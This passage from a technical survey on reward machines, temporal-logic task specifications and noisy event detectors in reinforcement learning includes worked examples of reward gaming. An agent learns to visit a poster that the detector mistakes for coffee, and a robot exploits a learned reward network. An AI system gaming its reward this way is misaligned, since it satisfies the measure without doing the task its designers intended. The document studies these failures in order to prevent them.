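The sequence formula is true of b, a, b because F requires only that the rest of the formula hold at some point, regardless of what came before. An agent that opens the record, authenticates the customer and opens the record again therefore satisfies the formula. The precedence formula rules this out, but an agent that does nothing satisfies it with probability 1, so training on precedence alone may produce such an agent. The response formula is true even of a run in which the agent opens the record and never authenticates anyone.

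Only ordered completion requires both steps and their order. It is equivalent to sequence and precedence together. It doesn't suit every customer, since some only want to know the opening hours. For them, the designer can combine precedence with a separate goal, as in (¬b W a) ∧ F answered.

In the office task from *Reward Machines*, entering the office before getting coffee does no harm, because the agent can still fetch some. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore specify the task in *LTL and Beyond* with the sequence formula, F(coffee ∧ F office), together with G ¬decoration. They add a third condition, that after getting coffee the agent is in the office only at the last step. Their agent receives a reward whenever the trace so far satisfies the formula, so without this condition it could collect the reward a second time.

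The readings also differ in when the verdict becomes final. *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic, event processing language and property specification patterns* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes temporary from permanent satisfaction and violation of a formula. Under ordered completion, opening a record too early is a permanent violation, so the designer can end the run there. Under the sequence formula, no violation is permanent while the run can continue. The response formula can switch between satisfied and violated until the run ends, since each new a requires a later b.

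None of the four formulas requires a fresh authentication for each record. The trace a, b, b satisfies all of them. A natural attempt to add this requirement is

(¬b W a) ∧ G(b → X(¬b W a)),

which applies the precedence rule again after every b. In LTLf this formula is false of the trace a, b, which is a perfectly good run, because b comes at the last step and X is always false there. With the weak next in place of X, the formula is correct.

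### SPECTRL

Robot tasks often need only a small part of this logic. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2019), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, designed a smaller language, SPECTRL, for users who have a sequence of high-level steps in mind. It has four constructs, given here with the wording of the later tutorial by Jothimurugan and colleagues:

- "eventually p" is true if the run reaches a state in which p holds.
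- "φ ensuring p" is true if the run satisfies φ and p holds at every step.
- "φ₁; φ₂" is true if the run splits into two parts, the first satisfying φ₁ and the second satisfying φ₂.
- "φ₁ or φ₂" is true if the run satisfies at least one of the two.

One of their examples is a quadcopter that has to fly to a location q, take a photograph and return to its owner at p, without hitting a building O or running out of power. The specification is

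(eventually q; eventually p) ensuring (avoid O ∧ fuel > 0).

The semicolon corresponds to the sequence reading, except that the second step must come strictly later than the first. The run b, a, b satisfies "eventually a; eventually b" because it can be split after a. To forbid an early b, the designer attaches a condition to the first part only, as in "(eventually a ensuring ¬b); eventually b". If the designer puts the same condition around the whole sequence, no run can satisfy it, because the condition forbids the b that the second part requires.

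SPECTRL leaves out parts of temporal logic so that software can derive intermediate rewards from the structure of a specification. As a result, it has no loops. The monitor its compiler produces can stay in a stage or move on, but never goes back to an earlier one. A specification can require a fresh authentication for each of three records by listing all the steps, but it can't require this for an unlimited number of records.

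### Lists, formulas and hand-written machines

A plain list of sub-goals is even easier to write, and people without special expertise could supply one in Okudo and Yamada's experiments. But a list does not define what counts as reaching each sub-goal. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani make this point about policy sketches, which are lists of task names. The names indicate only which tasks are the same, so the designer must supply the reward separately. A list also cannot specify what the agent must never do, and it has the sequence reading unless the designer adds a rule about early steps.

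Lists work badly when only part of the order matters. Camacho and colleagues give the example of building a bridge, for which the agent has to gather wood and iron, in either order, and then use the factory. Their formula is

F(wood ∧ F factory) ∧ F(iron ∧ F factory).

With ten materials instead of two, the formula has ten such parts. A designer using lists would have to write one for each of the 3,628,800 possible orders or impose an order the task does not require, which could force the agent to take a longer route.

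Formulas are also easy to combine. To add "and never go near a zombie" to the bridge task, a designer adds one condition, G ¬zombie, and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. Camacho and colleagues also let a designer attach a number to each formula, so that the reward at any moment is the sum of the numbers attached to the formulas that the trace so far satisfies. Delivering coffee could earn 1 and delivering mail 0.5, which restores some of the gradation that a single true-or-false formula lacks.

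Writing a reward machine directly makes sense when the designer already thinks in stages. For ordered completion, the machine needs four states: waiting for a, waiting for b, finished and failed. The designer can see each stage, put a different reward on each transition and draw a loop back to the start for the next customer. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* also has designers write the machine by hand, because translating a temporal formula tends to produce a large automaton in which the original task is hard to recognize. However, the number of states grows quickly when steps may come in any order. Collecting ten materials in any order gives 1,024 combinations of collected and missing items, and the designer would have to draw a state for each.

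### Distances, deadlines and objects

In LTL, an event is true or false, and time is a count of steps. A robot task may require the robot to come within one metre of a shelf and reach the dock at most 30 seconds later. Signal temporal logic (STL) can express this because it replaces events with inequalities over measured quantities and attaches time intervals to the operators. If "shelf" stands for 1 − (distance to the shelf) ≥ 0, and "dock" for the same inequality with the distance to the dock, the requirement is F(shelf ∧ F[0, 30] dock).

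STL also gives each run a robustness score, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The size of the score measures the margin. An inequality f ≥ 0 has the score f. The score of φ ∧ ψ is the smaller of the two scores, that of φ ∨ ψ is the larger, and ¬ reverses the sign. The score of F φ is the largest score of φ over the steps in the interval, and that of G φ is the smallest.

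Suppose a robot moves along a line and must come within 1 metre of station A, at 4 metres, and then within 1 metre of station B, at 9 metres. Its positions are 0, 3.5, 6 and 8.2. The best score for A is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the best for B is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so F(A ∧ F B) has a score of 0.2, the lower of the two. If the robot stops at 7.5 instead of 8.2, it is half a metre short of the zone around B and the score is −0.5, which gives a learner more information than a result that only records failure.

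The score is hard to use as a reward because it depends on the whole run. For example, standing at 8.2 should earn a reward only if the robot visited A earlier. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, note that earlier methods either added past states to the current one, which becomes unmanageable for long tasks, or allowed only part of the logic. Their own method builds an automaton with a clock instead.

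Bozkurt and colleagues also warn against maximizing the average score. A policy that scores 5 in 30% of runs and −0.5 in the other 70% averages 1.15, even though it violates the specification in most runs. A policy that scores 0.2 every time never violates the specification but has a lower average. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore maximize the satisfaction probability and use the average score only as an additional measure.

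Tasks about many objects raise a different difficulty. In LTLf, "the robot is holding package H123, which weighs less than 10 kilograms, at the pick-up point" is a single event, and someone has to program a detector for it. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, use a first-order temporal logic, in which the designer writes such a condition inside the formula:

(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² ∧ i = "H123" ∧ weight < 10.

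A general-purpose solver then checks the condition at each step. The designer can ask for another package by changing a constant instead of writing a new detector.

First-order logic also has quantifiers, "for every" and "there is", but in the grammar that Olivieri and colleagues use, each quantifier applies only within the condition for a single step. A designer can write "every package on the belt weighs less than 10 kilograms", but not "for every customer, authentication comes before opening that customer's record", because the second rule connects different steps involving the same customer. To express that rule, the designer has to add a table of authenticated customers to the state, which the formula can check each time a record is opened. Quantifiers, or terms that compare a variable's current value with its value at the next step, may also make it impossible to decide in general whether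 any run could satisfy a formula. Olivieri and colleagues use only a part of the logic that still translates into finite automata and adds no undecidability beyond that of the arithmetic or data types involved.

### What finite memory cannot express

Every LTLf formula can be translated into a finite automaton, but not every finite automaton can be translated into LTLf. For example, an automaton with two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", can specify that the agent presses the switch an even number of times, but no LTLf formula can. Camacho and colleagues list languages that are as expressive as finite automata, including regular expressions and linear dynamic logic on finite traces, though the latter has a less intuitive notation.

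Finite automata are also limited, because they cannot count without bound. For example, no finite automaton can specify the task "collect any number of parcels, then deliver exactly that many". An automaton with five states cannot have a different state for each of the six possible counts from zero to five, so at least two counts, say two and five, must lead to the same state. What it accepts from there is the same in both cases, so if it accepts five deliveries after five collections, it also accepts five deliveries after two. The same argument works for any fixed number of states.

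*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to the reward machine. A stack is a memory that can grow without limit but gives access only to the item on top. In the paper's example, an agent has to find a treasure in a maze and leave by retracing its path. As the agent goes in, the machine puts each move on the stack. As the agent leaves, the machine takes the moves off one by one and checks that the agent does the opposite of each.

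Extra memory makes learning harder, because the policy has to take it into account. With four directions and a path of up to 20 moves, there are about 1.5 trillion possible stacks. But in the maze, the agent needs to see only the top item to know where to go next, and that item is either one of the four directions or nothing, which leaves five possibilities. Varricchione and colleagues give a condition for checking when the top few items are enough.

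Other machines store numbers. Counting reward automata, which Varricchione and colleagues use for comparison, have counters, and two counters are enough to express anything a computer can recognize. But the policy must then work for every combination of counter values. SPECTRL's monitors have registers that hold real numbers, such as the closest the robot has come to an obstacle, though these are used to score how well a run satisfies the specification.

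None of this is necessary for most procedures, because their steps are known in advance. In the delivery task, a limit of, say, 20 parcels makes the task finite again, with a state for each number of parcels still on board.

### How people misread the formulas

Experiments give reason to doubt a common argument for formal specifications, that people can read them and check that they are right. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* after a roboticist introducing LTL at a research talk made a mistake that neither the speaker nor most of the audience noticed.

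They ran four rounds: 90 students, then 57, then 29 researchers who had met LTL before, and finally 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The first round served to find likely misunderstandings. In the later rounds, participants translated short formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether given traces satisfied given formulas. Writing was harder than reading:

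| Participants | Wrong, formula to English | Wrong, English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students | 24% | 47% |

Several of the errors concern the order of steps. About half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 confused "until" with "weak until". In the authentication example, "until" requires an authentication in every run, while "weak until" requires one only before a record. The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always", without which a → F b applies only if a holds at the first step.

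Some participants also assumed that F picks out the first matching state, the same mistake that makes the sequence formula look stricter than it is. Asked to write that a red light is on in exactly one state, they answered F(red ∧ X G ¬red). F may pick any red state, so this formula lets the light flash on and off many times before it goes out for good. Twelve students in the second round, three in the fourth and several researchers made this error, and Greenman and colleagues also found it in a published robotics paper.

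The students all came from one course at one university, and nobody had a tool for testing the formulas. Czepa and colleagues, however, found low scores in a larger experiment with different material. They randomly assigned 215 computer science students in Vienna to one of three languages: LTL, a language for queries over streams of events, or a catalogue of ready-made patterns such as "a precedes b" and "a leads to b", which are the precedence and response readings. Participants received training material a week in advance and then had 90 minutes to formalize five rules from banking, medicine and construction. Three experts graded the answers for whether they had the right meaning. The average scores were:

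| Participants | LTL | Event queries | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's students | 28% | 38% | 50% |
| Master's students | 31% | 50% | 47% |
| At least a year in industry | 31% | 44% | 49% |

The last row overlaps with the other two, since these participants were also students. Patterns helped, but the average score with them was still only about half. Participants also had little sense of how badly they did. Master's students agreed that their answer was correct in 46% of ratings for LTL, close to the 51% for patterns, although their LTL answers were much worse.

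Even people with experience of reading specifications may misjudge them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, whether sets of signal temporal logic constraints would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag. On average they were right 45% of the time.

The designer can catch many of these errors with short test traces. They write down a few runs, decide from the intended task whether each should pass, and use a program to evaluate the formula on them. Deciding what should pass takes no knowledge of logic. Two traces, "b, a, b" and "neither", are enough to distinguish the four readings of "a before b", because each formula gives a different pair of results.

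Czepa and colleagues themselves also make a mistake involving the trace with neither event. They give ¬activity₂ U activity₁ as a correct translation of "activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened". A run with neither activity satisfies the English rule but violates the formula, which should use weak until.

One of the banking rules in their experiment shows how an error can survive in a longer specification. A check of the customer's bank privilege (p) is followed by a check of creditworthiness (c), and both must take place before an assessment of risk (r). A phrase-by-phrase translation is

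G(p → F c) ∧ (¬r W p) ∧ (¬r W c).

The trace c, p, r, c satisfies all three parts, even though the assessment (r) comes before the creditworthiness check (c) that follows p. Adding ¬r W (p ∧ X(¬r W c)) rules out this trace, because it requires p and then c to occur before any assessment.

The designer has to choose the traces carefully. A missing "always" in the response formula does not show up if a is the first event in the trace, so one trace should begin with an empty step. Another should end with b, to catch a wrong "next", and a third should repeat b, to show whether one authentication covers several records. The method still depends on the designer thinking of the right cases. It also tests only the formula, so the verdict can be wrong even with a correct formula if the labelling function marks an authentication that never took place.

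## Detecting the steps and tracking progress with a state machine

A temporal logic formula is true or false of a whole run, but a learning agent needs a reward at every time step. To provide it, a labelling function detects which events have just happened, and a reward machine uses those events to track the agent's progress and assign the reward. The reward machine is usually small and easy to check. The labelling function is harder to get right, and an error in it can reward the agent for a step of the task it never completed.

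### From events to rewards

Toro Icarte and colleagues define the labelling function L on single steps. If the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, L(s, a, s′) is the set of events that are true at that step, such as {coffee}, or the empty set if nothing relevant happened. For a simulated office, L can be a few lines of code that look up the agent's square on a map.

A reward machine consists of:

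- a finite set U of states, which stand for stages of the task
- a start state u₀
- a set F of terminal states, which end the run
- a transition function δᵤ(u, σ), which gives the next state from the current state u and the set σ of events
- a reward function δᵣ(u, σ), which gives the reward for the step

The machine for the office task has two states besides the terminal ones, u₀ for "no coffee yet" and u₁ for "has coffee":

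| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₁ | office | end | 1 |
| u₁ | decoration | end | 0 |

For any other input, the machine stays in its current state and gives 0.

Suppose the agent starts on a square m between the office and the coffee machine. It first enters the office without coffee, then turns back to fetch some:

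| Step | Move | Event | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | m to office | office | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 1 | office to m | none | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | m to coffee machine | coffee | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| 3 | coffee machine to m | none | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | m to office | office | u₁ → end | 1 |

The moves at steps 0 and 4 are identical, but the reward is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The machine's reward, δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)), depends only on u and the current step, so it is Markovian once u is included in the state.

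The product MDP adds the machine's state to the environment's, so its states are pairs (s, u). When the agent takes action a, the pair changes to (s′, u′) with the environment's probability p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and with probability 0 otherwise. The machine therefore adds memory but no randomness. Since the product is an ordinary MDP, standard algorithms work on it. Q-learning, for example, keeps an entry Q(s, u, a) for each combination of square, machine state and action. Other algorithms use the machine's structure to learn faster.

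The policy also needs u as an input. On square m, the agent should turn towards the coffee machine when the state machine is in u₀ and towards the office when it is in u₁. A policy that takes only the square as input cannot distinguish these two stages, as in the earlier corridor example, even if the state machine computes every reward correctly.

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) tested this while training a single agent on up to ten grid tasks at once. An agent that received the machine's rewards and a description of the machine's current state kept a high success rate with all ten tasks, while one that received only the rewards struggled. The description also helped the agent tell the tasks apart, so the difference does not come from memory alone.

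A reward machine with a single state can express any Markovian reward, so a conventional hand-written reward is a reward machine without memory. A designer who adds states still has to choose the reward values. Toro Icarte and colleagues even let each state have its own complete reward function over s, a and s′, so a designer could, for instance, penalize fast movement only while the agent is carrying coffee.

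### Steps in a fixed order and in any order

A machine for n steps in a fixed order needs n + 1 states, one for each number of completed steps from 0 to n. If the agent may take the steps in any order, the machine has to record which steps are done, so it needs 2ⁿ states, one for each possible set of completed steps. For ten steps, a fixed order needs 11 states and a free order needs 1,024. On a grid of 100 squares with four actions, the Q-table has 4,400 entries for the fixed order and 409,600 for the free order. Tasks with a partial order fall in between. For example, two chains of five steps that the agent may interleave freely need 6 × 6 = 36 states.

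In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to reduce what the agent has to learn. In one of their tasks, an agent collects boxes from a grid and takes them to a station one at a time, in whatever order is quickest. The designer writes a compact machine with a counter for the remaining boxes, and software expands it into an ordinary reward machine. The expanded machine contains duplicate states. With two boxes, it has one state for having collected box 1 and then box 2, and another for the reverse, although in both the agent only has to go to the station.

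An agenda reward machine removes these duplicates by merging states that have the same distance from the start, the same set of remaining subtasks (the agenda) and the same current objective. The number of possible agendas still grows exponentially.

When the agent can choose between several boxes, a coupled reward machine has a separate state for each box, and the agent counts as being in all of these states until it collects one. Each state then corresponds to a single subtask. The agent learns one policy for reaching each box and one for reaching the station, and reuses them at every stage. To decide which box to fetch next, it estimates for each machine state how many steps are left until the whole task is complete, and chooses the state with the lowest estimate. In the two-box example, starting with box 2 takes 10 steps and starting with box 1 takes 12, so the agent fetches box 2 first.

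For eight boxes on a grid of 100 squares, an agenda machine has 510 states before the end, so its Q-table needs 204,000 entries. The coupled machine needs nine policies of 400 entries each, or 3,600 in total, plus 1,279 estimates of remaining steps. Only the number of estimates still grows exponentially, and each estimate is a single number.

Sharing policies in this way can work poorly when the best way to do one subtask depends on the next. Levina and colleagues tested this on a task where the agent has to touch moving balls, and may need to slow down before one ball to be in a good position for another. They therefore reduce the reward for a subtask when the whole run takes longer than the best run so far. Without this correction, the agent settled on slower solutions.

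The coupled method found an optimal policy with both two and eight boxes, whereas ordinary reward machines ran out of memory with more than five. It was also the only method that got a simulated two-legged robot to reach four positions in any order. With three positions, it was slower at first than some alternatives. The agent always started from the same position, so it never had to adapt the order to a new start.

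### When the detector is wrong

So far the labels have been correct, but in practice they may come from a camera or a trained classifier that can make mistakes. If the detector misses the coffee, the machine stays in u₀ and the agent earns nothing for a correct delivery. If the detector reports coffee when there is none, the machine moves to u₁ and the agent earns a reward of 1 for arriving without coffee.

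The second error is worse than its frequency suggests, because the agent can learn to cause it. Suppose the direct route enters the office at step 5 and the route by the coffee machine at step 15, as in the earlier example with the coffee bonus. A poster of a coffee cup, which the detector always mistakes for coffee, hangs one step off the direct route, so visiting it adds two steps. With γ = 0.95, the discounted return is 0.463 for fetching real coffee and 0.698 for visiting the poster, so the optimal policy visits the poster.

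Hand-written rewards also depend on detectors, since a bonus for reaching the coffee machine requires detecting the agent's arrival. But a false detection affects only that one bonus, whereas in a reward machine it changes the state, which affects every later reward and decision in the run.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot cannot reliably distinguish gold from worthless iron pyrite, but it has an estimate of the probability that each square contains gold. For one of the pyrite squares, the estimate is 0.6. If the robot treats any estimate above 0.5 as a detection, digging there moves the state machine to "has gold", and the robot sets off for the depot with nothing of value.

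In their setting, the true reward is available during training, so the robot gets no reward for pyrite. The false label still harms it, because the robot acts as if it were at the wrong stage of the task. When the detector also generates the reward, as in the office with the poster, the agent has no true reward to correct the error.

An alternative to trusting each label is to track a belief, a probability for each machine state. After each step, the new belief in u′ is the sum of

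(old belief in u) × (probability of the event set σ)

over all pairs of u and σ for which δᵤ(u, σ) = u′. The policy then receives the belief in place of a single state.

This update assumes that the detector's errors at different steps are independent, which is often false. If the robot digs twice on the square with the estimate of 0.6, its belief that it has gold rises to 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, and after five digs it is 0.99. The belief should stay at 0.6, because digging again reveals nothing new about the square. Li and colleagues warn that such errors can lead to dangerous behaviour. They instead train a model to estimate the machine's state directly from the whole history, so it can learn that repeated readings of the same square add no information.

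*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) improves the belief differently, using the detector's measured error rates and knowledge of which events can occur together. In its grid world, every object has both a colour and a shape, so a report of "red" with no shape is probably a mistake. In the paper's worked example, such a report raises the belief that the agent has reached a red object to only about 6%, but "red" and "circle" reported together raise it to 84%.

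The reward also depends on the belief. At each step, the agent receives the change in the total reward it is expected to have earned so far. If later evidence shows that a detection was probably false, the expected total falls and the agent loses the reward it gained from that detection.

To measure the effect of label errors, Parac and Ardon used a task in which the agent has to visit six objects, red before blue and blue before green. They reversed each of the five labels at every step with a fixed probability, then judged success by the true events:

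| Labels reversed | Runs with a wrong machine state | Success, trusting labels | Success, independent updates | Success, improved belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 98% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 15% | 84% | 74% | 91% |
| 2% | 46% | 55% | 0% | 79% |
| 5% | 75% | 16% | 0% | 52% |

The second column applies to an agent that trusts every label. Even with a detector that is right 98% of the time, this agent loses track of the stage in almost half of the runs because errors accumulate. With five labels, about one step in ten contains at least one error. Using the simple belief worked worse on this task than using no belief, because its probability spread over many machine states. On a shorter task with three objects to visit and others to avoid, it worked better than trusting the labels when at least 2% of the labels were wrong.

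The improved belief depends on knowing how often the detector is wrong. When 5% of the labels were wrong and the agent assumed 10%, success fell from 52% to 0%. Assuming half the true rate did no harm. Measuring the rate requires some correctly labelled runs, so this approach reduces but does not remove the need for labelling.

### Learning the machine from experience

If nobody can write the machine, software can try to infer it from the agent's runs. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that does this when the labels are uncertain. The program samples possible event sequences from each run's labels, then searches for a machine that explains whether the run reached the goal, failed or remained incomplete. It minimizes the length of the machine's description plus a penalty for each sequence the machine misclassifies,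 so a few false labels do not force it to add states. When the machine no longer matches the outcomes, the program infers a new one, and the agent discards its policy and starts learning again.

They express the noise as the probability that an event happened, given that the sensor reports it. This probability can be low even for an accurate sensor if the event is rare. Suppose the agent is at the coffee machine in 1% of steps, and the sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not the agent is there. Then half of the sensor's reports of coffee are false.

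The tests used three office tasks. In some tests, only the sensors for the first events were noisy, with a probability of 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5 (lower values mean more noise). Agents with inferred machines did about as well as agents with hand-written ones, except at 0.5 on the task of collecting coffee and mail, and at 0.8 and 0.5 on the task of visiting four places in order. When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the method worked reliably down to about 0.75, but at 0.5 it did not finish within 24 hours.

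*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to continuous environments by replacing its tables with neural networks. The extended method performed about as well as methods with hand-written machines and better than a recurrent network, which has to learn from experience what to remember.

Both versions start with named events and sensors for them. Dewidar and Umili (2025) drop this requirement too in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*. They represent the machine's transitions as tables of probabilities and the detector as a neural network, and train both together to predict the rewards in recorded runs. On navigation tasks with images or coordinates as input, agents with these machines generally earned more reward than agents with recurrent networks, especially when the task also included items to avoid.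 For the experiments, Dewidar and Umili assumed that the number of different events was known. The events have no names, so anyone checking the order has to work out what each one stands for.

Inferring a machine still requires something that distinguishes correct runs from incorrect ones. For this, Parać and colleagues assume that the agent learns for certain how each run ended, and Dewidar and Umili train on the true rewards. If arriving at the office earns a reward of 1 with or without coffee, no program can infer from the rewards that coffee must come first. These methods are useful when people can judge a finished run but find it hard to write down the rule.

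### Training a detector on labelled runs

A designer who knows the order of the steps but has no way to detect them can write the state machine by hand and train a detector separately. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to recognize events, using recorded runs with correct labels. A hand-written machine then turned the detected events into rewards, and an agent learned new tasks from these rewards without ever seeing a true reward.

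In the grid world with coloured shapes, the recorded runs came from random movement. The agent still learned to visit three triangles in a given order every time, and scored 0.94 out of 1 on visiting all six objects in the required colour order. In a simulation with a robot arm, two drawers and three boxes, each recorded run involved at most one box, but the agent learned to lift the red, blue and green boxes in turn. It scored lower, 0.61, on revealing the green box if it was in a closed drawer and then lifting it.

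For comparison, they trained another network on the same recordings to predict the reward for each whole task directly. In the robot simulation, the agent found behaviour that this network scored highly but that earned almost no reward under the true labels. The office poster is a smaller example of the same problem. Detecting "the red box is off the table" is easier than judging a whole sequence, and the training data contain many more examples of it.

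With only the detectors and the machine, however, the robot scored 0 on all three tasks. It also needed potential-based shaping that estimated how close it was to causing the next event. A potential that depended only on the machine's state did not help, because the state changes only when an event such as opening a drawer or lifting a box occurs, and random movements almost never cause one.

### Machines and detectors written by language models

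Large language models can now use a text description to draft both the state machine and the code that detects the steps. In ARM-FM, GPT-4o writes the reward machine, a Python program to detect each event, and a short instruction for each state. A second model criticizes the draft over several rounds, and a person can approve or correct the result.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested these machines on grid puzzles with keys and locked doors, on robot manipulation, and in a Minecraft-like world where the agent has to gather wood, stone and iron before it can mine a diamond. On three of the hardest puzzles, agents with a machine earned nearly perfect rewards, while agents without one made no progress. Agents with a machine also completed the whole sequence in the Minecraft-like world, and on most of the robot tasks they succeeded more often than an agent rewarded only at the end.

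In many of these tasks the environment imposes the order, so the machine mainly acts as reward shaping, and the results show that GPT-4o can write useful intermediate rewards. They are weaker evidence about tasks in which the agent could skip a step and still reach the goal. The detectors can also read the simulation's internal state, and a robot in a real building has no equivalent access.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested how reliable the drafts are by having open models of different sizes write specifications for 1,000 grid tasks. Larger models wrote correct specifications more often. Some models wrote valid state machines more reliably than correct detection code. Another language model graded the specifications, so the scores depend on its judgment.

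Parac and Ardon used a stricter check, testing whether state machines written by a language model accepted the same event sequences, up to a length of 15, as machines written by experts. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, wrote ten machines for each of 12 tasks. When the model also had to choose the events, 114 of the 120 machines matched the experts'. The other six were malformed, for example because two transitions applied to the same input. Software can detect such errors before training starts. When the model was given the experts' list of events, all 120 machines matched.

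The high score depended on asking the model for a separate small state machine for each independent part of the task, which software then combined. When the model had to write one machine for the whole task, it failed in all ten attempts on each of three robot tasks whose parts could be done in several orders. The task descriptions were also unusually explicit, such as "Go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle", so the results don't show how a model handles an ambiguous phrase such as "authenticate before opening the record".

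For the detectors, they used the same model to answer one question at a time about an image, such as "Is the drawer open?" Querying the model at every training step would have been too slow, so they trained a small network to imitate its answers. In the grid world, the model's answers were right 99.6% of the time. In the robot scenes, the model was right about whether the drawer was unlocked in 98% of frames and whether the cube was inside it in 99%, but about whether the drawer was open in only 75%. It was right about whether the window was fully open in 59% of frames, while always answering "no" would have been right in 64%.

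The next table gives success rates for six of the 12 tasks, with the language model's labels and with perfect labels. The first column of results is for agents rewarded when the model classified the whole task as complete.

| Task | Model judges whole task | Machine, model's labels | Machine, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: red, green, then blue triangle | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Grid: six objects, red before blue before green | 0% | 98% | 99% |
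| Robot: open drawer and window | 73% | 98% | 98% |
| Robot: close drawer and window, then lock both | 9% | 53% | 97% |
| 3D room: red, green, then blue box | 20% | 74% | 75% |
| 3D room: red, blue, then green ball, never a box | 18% | 56% | 58% |

Judging the whole task works so poorly in large part because a single image does not show what the agent did earlier. In a separate test, Parac and Ardon asked the model to estimate progress on the task "reach a triangle, then a circle" from images in random order. The correlation between its estimates and the true order of the images was 0.54. It rose to 0.88 when the grid marked visited objects in yellow, and to 0.99 when they split each run at the first sub-goal and had the model assess the two parts separately.

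The bad detector did much more harm in one of the robot's two window tasks than in the other. The agent opened the drawer and window in 98% of runs despite the poor labels, because the machine also tracked whether each was unlocked and so ruled out many false reports. The rate was 59% when the agent trusted the labels and used a machine without these extra states. Closing and locking both was the only task that required detecting a closed drawer and window, and the improved belief could not make up for the detector's errors. In the 3D room, perfect labels hardly changed the results, so the remaining failures came from difficulty in learning to act.

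These figures also depend on the learning algorithm. Using a different one with the same labels raised success at closing and locking from 53% to 92%, but lowered success at putting the cube in the drawer from 87% to 61%. Experts wrote the state machines and event lists used to train all the agents, so the success rates do not reflect errors that a language model might make in drafting them.

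## Training an agent on one task with a deadline

A state machine lets an agent track which stage of the task it has reached, but the agent still has to learn how to get through the stages. The easiest case to analyse is a single task that the agent must finish within a fixed number of steps, H. For such a task, a very simple reward has the same optimal policies as the specification. But an untrained agent almost never earns this reward, and most training methods in this field try to get around that problem.

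### One reward at the deadline

In their tutorial, Jothimurugan and colleagues define the reward as 1 after H steps if the run satisfies the specification, and 0 otherwise. If the steps are numbered from 0 to H − 1 and γ is the discount factor, a run that satisfies the specification has a return of γᴴ⁻¹ and any other run has a return of 0. A policy's expected return is therefore γᴴ⁻¹ times its satisfaction probability. This factor is the same for every policy, so expected return and satisfaction probability rank policies in the same order. Guarantees about learning from rewards over a fixed number of steps, such as bounds on the amount of experience needed to get close to the optimum, therefore also apply to learning to satisfy the specification.

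The reward has to come at the deadline, not when the agent finishes the task. Suppose a safe route in the office always delivers the coffee at step 15, while a shortcut delivers it at step 9 but breaks a decoration in 20% of runs. With γ = 0.95 and a reward of 1 on delivery, the shortcut is worth 0.8 × γ⁹ ≈ 0.504 and the safe route γ¹⁵ ≈ 0.463, so the optimal policy takes the shortcut even though the safe route satisfies the specification more often. If the reward comes at the end of a 40-step run instead, the shortcut is worth 0.108 and the safe route 0.135.

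The office machine in the previous section gives its reward on delivery, so with discounting it has this flaw wherever faster routes are riskier. Setting γ to 1 also removes the flaw, and we can do that here because every run ends.

With a deadline, the best action can also depend on how much time is left. If the safe route takes 12 steps, the agent should take it when 20 steps are left, but when only 10 are left, only the shortcut can get it there in time. The agent's state therefore has to include the time as well as the machine's state. On a grid of 100 squares with four actions, two machine states and a deadline of 40 steps, including the time increases the Q-table from 800 entries to 32,000.

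### A reward the agent almost never sees

If all entries in a Q-table start at 0 and every reward so far has been 0, each update leaves the entry at 0. The agent learns nothing until a run happens to satisfy the whole specification, which is very unlikely for a long sequence. If an untrained agent has a one in ten chance of reaching each sub-goal after the one before it, including the first, it completes a sequence of five about once in 100,000 runs.

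Toro Icarte and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints to run back and forth between two points, with a reward for each completed lap and 1,000 steps per run. A standard learning algorithm that received the reward machine's state as an input, but made no other use of the machine, was still no better than random after 30 million training steps, which took more than three days to compute.

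### Replaying each step for every stage

Toro Icarte and colleagues address this by letting the learning algorithm use the machine's structure. Their method, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), generates several experiences from each step. After the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, the software works out, for each of the machine's states, where the machine would have moved and what reward it would have given. It then passes all these experiences to the learning algorithm, although only one of them really happened.

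Suppose the agent walks into the office without coffee. The real experience, in machine state u₀ ("no coffee yet"), has a reward of 0, while the imagined one, in u₁ ("has coffee"), has a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the imagined experience raises the table entry for entering the office with coffee from 0 to 0.5, even though the agent has never held coffee. By the time the agent finds the coffee machine, it may already know the way to the office.

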